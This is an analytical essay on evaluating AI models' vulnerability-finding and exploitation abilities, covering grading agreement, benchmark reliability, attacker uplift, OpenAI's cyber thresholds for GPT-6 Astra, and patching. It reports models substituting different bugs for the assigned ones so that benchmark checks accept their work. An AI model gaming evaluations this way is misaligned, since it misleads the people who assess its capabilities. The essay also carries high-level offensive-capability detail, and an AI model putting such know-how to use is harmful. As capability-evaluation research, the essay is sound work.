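At least two people should grade each task independently. Ordinary Cohen's kappa, which Wang and colleagues used for their yes-or-no judge, treats every disagreement as equally serious. On an ordered scale, however, confusing grades 1 and 2 is a smaller error than confusing grades 0 and 5. Weighted kappa takes the size of each disagreement into account:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij)

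Here o_ij is the share of cases that the first grader graded i and the second graded j, and e_ij is the share expected by chance, as in ordinary kappa. The weight w_ij can be the difference between grades i and j, so agreement has a weight of 0.

Suppose two teams of two graders each rate 20 bugs as near, middle or far. Every grader calls 7 bugs near, 6 middle and 7 far.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
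| Same grade | 16 | 16 |
| One grade apart | 4 | 0 |
| Two grades apart | 0 | 4 |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.78 | 0.56 |

With these totals, random grades would differ by 0.91 on average. Team 1's grades differ by 4/20 = 0.20 on average, so its weighted kappa is 1 − 0.20/0.91 = 0.78. Team 2 has the same number of disagreements, but each is twice as large, so its average difference is 0.40 and its weighted kappa is 0.56.

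Some analysts square the differences, which penalises large disagreements more. The two teams would then score 0.86 and 0.43. The testers should therefore choose the weights before grading and publish the table of grades so that others can recalculate the result. If the grid has only two levels, they should also report how often the graders put a task in different cells, because even a one-step disagreement, between grades 3 and 4 on the root-cause scale, moves the task from near to far.

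Grading exploits takes an extra stage, because two graders who divide the same exploit into different steps cannot compare their grades. They should first agree on a list of steps and then grade each step independently. The evaluation should check agreement on the list separately, because graders can reach a high kappa for the grades even if they needed hours of discussion to settle the list.

### People, AI judges and automatic checks

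Automatic checks are fast and repeatable, and they work well for questions such as whether an exploit can read a secret number. Lee and Brumley use them throughout ExploitBench because an AI judge can be biased and may score the same exploit differently the next time.

Such checks are less reliable for identifying a bug. CyberGym accepts a trigger if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed one. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined a run in which the model GLM-5.3 passed this check on 1,286 of 1,507 tasks (85.3%). They judged that 89 of the accepted triggers hit a different bug and that 10 lacked enough evidence. Without these 99, the pass rate falls to 78.8%.

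In one case, the intended bug was in HarfBuzz, a software library that arranges letters on a screen. The bug affected the code that reads one kind of font table, but GLM-5.3 triggered a different error, an unchecked number in the code for another font format. The fixed version happened to repair that error too, so the automatic check accepted the trigger.

The check can also reject a correct answer. Ding and Wu found 217 tasks whose "fixed" version apparently still contained part or all of the intended bug, so a valid trigger might crash both versions. A related problem is that a single failed exploit is weak evidence that the root cause is gone. When Heldt and colleagues tested repairs, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals after a defender had stopped the first one, although these intervals were not independent.

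AI judges can read the code and consider whether two crashes have the same cause. They can also search for earlier uses of a technique, which an automatic check cannot easily do. But AI judges may be less accurate than their agreement suggests. When Ding and Wu had a language model check the materials of all 1,507 tasks twice, the two rounds agreed on 1,400. Both rounds used the same model and instructions, so they could repeat the same mistake. A blind review of a sample of the agreed answers led to two corrections. Experts rejected both of the model's answers in four of the 107 disagreements.

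The 78.8% also depends partly on a language model's judgement, and Ding and Wu call for independent validation. Their audit still shows that a test of both distances needs to check root causes even if its tasks are sound, because 3.7% of the triggers that CyberGym accepted on tasks without apparent flaws in their materials hit the wrong bug.

Human experts can justify a grade and recognise an old technique in an unfamiliar form. But they are slow, and they may overlook precedents outside their own field or underrate what is possible. An expert who knows one program well could also call a method obvious when others would consider it new.

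Each of the three methods is most useful for a different part of the work. Automatic checks can establish whether the agent triggered the bug and gained each power. AI judges can then compare the root cause with the target and propose grades for the exploit's steps, citing a source for each claimed precedent. Experts should settle uncertain cases and every claim that a step is unprecedented. They should also grade a random sample of the steps on which the AI judges agreed, without seeing the judges' grades or knowing which model produced the exploit.

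### Would one measure of cost be better?

The strongest practical objection is that this grading may be unnecessary. Testers could estimate how many hours or dollars each task would take a human expert, then see how large a task each model can complete by that measure. Everyone understands these units, and one number covers both the search and the exploit. They may also be closer to how attackers think. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that attackers' choices are economic, and that cheaper discovery of new vulnerabilities does not increase attackers' capability proportionally.

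Distance does not measure difficulty, so it cannot replace useful information such as how long experts take. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite a study in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

But a single total for expert time doesn't show which part of the work a model has made easier. Suppose two attacks each take an expert 40 hours. The first needs 35 hours to find the bug and 5 to exploit it, while the second needs 5 and 35. An AI system that cuts search time by 90% but doesn't help with exploitation reduces the first attack to 8.5 hours and the second to 35.5. No one could predict this difference from the original totals. Separate times for finding and exploiting the bug would help, but they still wouldn't show whether the expert spent that time on a new idea or on repeated attempts with an old method.

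Dollar costs also change for reasons unrelated to the task. GPT-5.5's runs in ExploitBench cost about a fifth as much in Codex as in the standard software, with slightly better results. Lee and Brumley found that sending requests directly to a model's provider halved the cost without changing the scores, because the provider could reuse earlier text. Prices for human work can similarly reflect the market for exploits as well as their difficulty. Vela explains that Google raised its Linux rewards because it had to match researchers' expectations to attract them.

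Measuring distance in expert hours avoids some of these problems, but the result depends on who the expert is and what they already know. A specialist who has just read about a technique may apply it in an afternoon, while an equally skilled researcher who has not may need weeks to work it out. A figure in hours therefore needs a date and a description of what the expert knew, much as an exploitation grade needs a date and a set of known techniques.

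The objection is partly testable. Testers could record expert hours for every task in the grid and set some tasks aside. They would then try to predict which of those tasks a model solves, using hours alone, the two distances alone, and all three together. If the distances do not improve on the prediction from hours, then hours are good enough for forecasting success, though the distances would still be needed to describe what was new in an attack.

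## What does each distance say about the help AI gives an attacker?

A model can do well on tasks that are far in both root cause and exploitation and still add little to what a particular attacker could already do. *Offensive uplift* is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with an AI system over what the same attacker achieves without it. For one attacker, one target and one time limit:

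uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

A benchmark score measures how often the model succeeds alone, so it is neither of these probabilities. A model that exploits 40% of a set of bugs adds a great deal for someone who could exploit none of them, but perhaps nothing for a team that could already exploit the same 40%. A model with a low score can also provide a large uplift, since it may still manage the one step that an attacker can't.

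### Three attackers

Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of finding a suitable bug and a 2% chance of exploiting it. A skilled bug finder who cannot write exploits has chances of 60% and 5%, and an expert team with a stock of techniques has 50% and 80%. One AI system finds bugs 60% of the time, another exploits them 60% of the time, and a third does both. If attackers leave each step to whoever is better at it, these invented numbers give the following chances of success:

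| Attacker | No AI | AI that finds | AI that exploits | AI that does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.04% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 36% |
| Bug finder | 3% | 3% | 36% | 36% |
| Expert team | 40% | 48% | 40% | 48% |

The system that does both steps would score 36% on a benchmark that required both. Its uplift is about 36 percentage points for the novice, 33 for the bug finder and 8 for the expert team. The table leaves out speed, which may be the expert team's main gain, because a team that works ten times as fast can attack ten times as many targets.

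Exploitation distance depends on which techniques count as known. To measure uplift, we should count only the techniques the attacker already knows. A technique that every kernel specialist knows is still new to a novice, so a short distance from public exploits doesn't mean the uplift is small.

The novice can also skip the search by starting from a patched bug. The Hacker News' *N-day is Becoming N-Hour. Patching Faster Won't Save You* (2026) summarises Anthropic's tests of this. Mythos Preview received patches and the program versions from before and after them, and built eight code-execution exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also triggered 18 of 21 Windows kernel bugs and used eight of them to take full control of the system, at about $2,000 each. Axios gave 31 minutes as the time to a first Windows exploit, but this article gives it as the time to the fastest crash. Anthropic's public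 models, with their safeguards on, also built exploits, but fewer.

Old bugs and familiar methods are enough for much real crime. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) covers a review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025 by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In that review, most compromises came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known vulnerabilities. Many of those vulnerabilities presumably already had a working exploit, which would leave less for AI to add. AI would help a novice most when a bug is public but no exploit for it is.

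The bug finder gains little from more bugs and a lot from help with exploitation, even if the AI uses only known techniques. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a pipeline of AI agents that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel through which an ordinary user can take full control of a machine. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the agents suspected 2,308 bugs, triggered 1,724, and then tried to exploit the most promising on machines with the standard protections of a common Linux distribution. They succeeded on 948, or 55% of the bugs they had triggered. A person with a similar set of crashes and access to the same model might get a similar result, although OpenAI's own security team ran the pipeline.

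An expert team already has most of what a near exploit requires. AI can save the team time and help it look for new bugs that fit its old exploits. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan writes that OpenAI's o3 model could make experts "significantly more efficient and effective". Heelan had found a use-after-free by hand in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code and was using it to test o3 when the model found a second, unknown vulnerability. This is one expert's account, and it doesn't measure the time saved.

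AI gives such a team a new ability only if it finds bugs the team would miss or devises techniques the team doesn't know. In a sample of 166 exploits from the Linux run, OpenAI's researchers counted 10 techniques they had never seen. Help Net Security reports that outside experts on kernel exploitation didn't know them either. This is better evidence for grade 3 steps than the single V8 exploit in ExploitBench, because two groups of experts considered several techniques. But OpenAI has not published the details, so nobody else can search for precedents. The count also doesn't show how many of the 166 exploits used a new technique, since one technique may appear in dozens of them.

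None of these results comes from a trial in which comparable people attempted the same attacks with and without AI. Such a trial would need to include all three kinds of attacker, because we can infer almost nothing about experts from a result for novices. It would also need to measure finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them separately.

### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

AI developers set capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A model reaches either level by meeting one of two conditions.

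| Level and condition | Finding and exploiting | Novelty required |
|---|---|---|
| High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Not mentioned separately | None |
| High: automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Both | None |
| Critical: finds and develops working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention | Both | The bug must be a zero-day |
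| Critical: devises and executes novel attack strategies against hardened targets from a high-level goal | Not mentioned separately | The strategy must be new |

Two of the conditions require a model to both find and exploit bugs. A model that could exploit any bug it was given but find none would meet neither condition, even though it would be exactly what the skilled bug finder needs. It might still count as High, because the general wording for that level covers any model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

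The novelty in the Critical conditions doesn't match either distance. A zero-day is new to the vendor, but it may be a near-copy of an old bug, and its exploit may use only known techniques. The framework doesn't define a "novel" strategy, so a new combination of familiar steps might qualify. OpenAI says novel operations, such as those with new zero-days, are usually the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". But 588 of the 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux run were previously unknown, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Zero-days in Linux are therefore no longer scarce for anybody with access to such a model, though many may be predictable variants.

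The cyber thresholds also don't specify an attacker or a baseline. The High threshold for biology specifies both, since it concerns help to "novice" actors relative to the tools of 2021. For cybersecurity, the framework makes a comparison with existing tools only in its rules for choosing which risks to track. The harm must be one that people could not cause with existing tools, such as those of 2021, at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker. A model can therefore cross a cyber threshold without anyone measuring how much it helps a particular attacker.

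Other OpenAI documents come closer to uplift. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the risk as lower barriers to entry for malicious actors or greater impact from their attacks. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, High includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, which is a much lower bar than automating them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates their work. This is a good objection for the expert team, which could gain a great deal from a model that still needs guidance at every step, but it matters less for the novice, who cannot provide that guidance.

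### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its then-unreleased model Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) restates both conditions for the threshold but doesn't say which one Astra met. The examples mostly concern zero-day exploits, so Astra more likely met the condition about those.

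The perfect score on ExploitBench is the weakest part of the evidence. That benchmark provides the bug and the patch, so it doesn't test discovery, which the zero-day condition requires. Memory may also have inflated the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug, CVE-2023-6702, then recalled a different V8 bug and used it to run its own code. In OpenAI's version of the scoring, running code on any of five attempts earns credit for all 16 capabilities. A score of 100% therefore doesn't establish that Astra exploited all 41 intended bugs.

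OpenAI then built a newer set of 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities, all disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra ran its own code much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. Here the model again departed from the assigned bugs, but this is more worrying because it could not have remembered published exploits for the zero-days.

In the most relevant tests, Astra was asked to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to contribute ideas. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox, but the experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the chain,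 which took another 12 hours.

Those 12 hours are rare evidence of how much work it takes to get from a laboratory exploit to one for software that people use. We can't infer the exploitation distance from them, because OpenAI has withheld the mechanics and Astra may have spent the time on small adjustments or on a new technique.

In the operating system, Astra gained full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours. OpenAI's two descriptions of this test differ slightly. *Path to Astra* reports that the model chained multiple vulnerabilities, whereas the system card describes an exploit that used one of the several it had found. The difference affects how to grade the exploit, because a chain of several bugs has several starting points.

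The results from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive skills, are more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's own tests, because the targets may have differed and Irregular's environment had no public internet access.

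The evidence is strong that Astra can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in some well-protected systems without human ideas. The evidence is weaker that it can do so in "many" such systems, as the threshold requires. OpenAI still had good reason to choose the stricter level, since waiting for proof would have meant developing the model under weaker controls. But the decision doesn't establish that Astra's work is novel in either root cause or exploitation. The published documents don't compare its bugs with earlier ones or list its techniques.

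OpenAI writes that in its threat assessment it looks at whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs, for both small and well-resourced operations. That is the right comparison, but the tests in the system card don't measure uplift either, because they compare Astra with an older model and not with people who have no model. The next version of the framework could address this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a revision was under way.

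### From a benchmark exploit to a usable attack

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. They expected exploit development to then need far less specialist knowledge and become "increasingly commoditized". Prices since then support their prediction. The Linux run cost $1,213,430 in API fees, or about $1,280 per exploited vulnerability, excluding the cost of having researchers review every exploit.

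However, access has not kept up with ability. For the Linux work, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in security. NDTV reports that in November 2026 OpenAI offered it only to a small group of vetted customers. A skill becomes a commodity when anyone can buy it, so the prediction depends on how well such restrictions hold and how soon unrestricted models become as capable.

An exploit that earns full marks in ExploitBench also falls short of a real attack. Lee and Brumley run V8 in its own test program, and the model can submit as many attempts as it likes. It keeps credit for a capability even if a later attempt fails to reproduce it, whereas a real attacker may need the exploit to work the first time. OpenAI cautions that the benchmark is not a production browser. To take over a Chrome user's computer, an attacker would normally also have to get the victim to open a malicious page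 and escape the browser's outer sandbox.

The Linux exploits have a similar limit. They work only for somebody who can already run programs on the machine, so a novice who buys one still needs a way to get that access. The Hacker News lists delivery, targeting and evasion as work that remains after the exploit is finished. Evasion was Astra's weakest area in a set of 22 small challenges from Irregular. The model's average success rate was 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation and in simulated network attacks, but 52% in evasion.

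Some benchmark failures hardly matter to an attacker. In an early stage of the Linux project, agents claimed 200 root exploits, and reviewers found that 20 of them used a different zero-day from the assigned one. A strict grader would reject those 20, but an attacker would find them just as useful.

The commodity view is therefore most convincing for turning a known bug into an exploit with mostly known techniques. This is the part of the work that the skilled bug finder lacks, and it used to give defenders time. There is much less evidence that the view holds for complete attacks, especially ones that must work the first time and stay hidden.

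### What defenders can do about each

If AI is good at finding near variants, an incomplete patch becomes more dangerous, because it reveals where the faulty code is and leaves part of the fault in place. Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026) describes a study by Oren Yomtov of Terra Security, who searched public advisories for fixes that later turned out to be incomplete or easy to bypass. The share of such fixes among open-source fixes on GitHub rose about eightfold in 2026. Fixes for bugs that attackers had exploited failed in one of these ways about four times as often as other fixes from the same vendors.

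Yomtov thinks the fourfold difference exists because more people study those patches. The eightfold rise could have the same explanation. Developers may be writing patches no worse than before while more researchers, some using AI, check them.

In March 2026, the developers of Roundcube, a webmail program, blocked links to private network addresses to try to stop attackers from making the server contact them. They missed other ways of writing the same addresses, and fixed those gaps over three more advisories, in May, July and August. On the root-cause scale, the later flaws would mostly be grade 1, the same error reached by another path.

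The remedy is for developers to look for any path the patch leaves open before they publish it. Yomtov advises them to attack their own fix and check whether it covers the whole class of bug. Stone estimated that better patches and regression tests, which check that an old bug has not returned, could have prevented at least half of the zero-days detected in early 2022. CISA wants vendors to eliminate whole classes of vulnerability, which would also remove bugs that nobody has found. For memory errors, that often means rewriting large programs in safer languages, which can take years.

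When an AI devises a new exploitation method, searching for variants of a known bug won't stop the method from working on unrelated bugs. Defenders instead need a mitigation, which can block the technique whatever bug it starts from. OpenAI's 10 new techniques are a difficult case because defenders need the details to design mitigations, but publishing those details would help attackers until the mitigations exist.

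Mitigations may also delay attackers for less time than they used to, if a model can adapt an exploit to stronger defences in 12 hours. That makes fast patching more important. Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities* reports Microsoft's figures for how long patches take to arrive. The median is about two weeks for Windows workstations and more than a month for Windows servers, while Linux servers can take over ten weeks. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the first exploit was ready less than an hour after Mozilla published the fix in its source code. The release with that fix was still 18 days away, so even a user who installed every update at once would have been exposed until then.

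Defenders can't patch every bug at once, so they rank bugs by how likely attackers are to exploit them. Microsoft links only about 2,000 of nearly 383,000 disclosed vulnerabilities to real attacks, which makes ranking worthwhile. But the rankings partly reflect how hard exploitation is for people. The Windows bugs that Mythos Preview fully exploited include one that Microsoft had labelled "Exploitation Unlikely". As exploitation gets easier, defenders should give less weight to its difficulty and more to what an attacker would gain.

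AI can also write patches, and ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports OpenAI's view that automated patches are now "essential". In the Linux project, the agents wrote a patch for each flaw, and OpenAI's researchers reviewed them before sending any to the kernel's maintainers. When the scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, the maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948 vulnerabilities and had patches in preparation for another 43. Another 299 were in reporting and public discussion, which attackers could also read.

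Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long term, but warns that the transition may be "tumultuous". One reason, shown by the Linux figures, is that the agents listed the suspected bugs in 12 hours, but people need much longer to review and accept the repairs. Rushing the review is also risky, because a patch that stops only the agent's trigger would leave a grade 1 variant for the next model to find.
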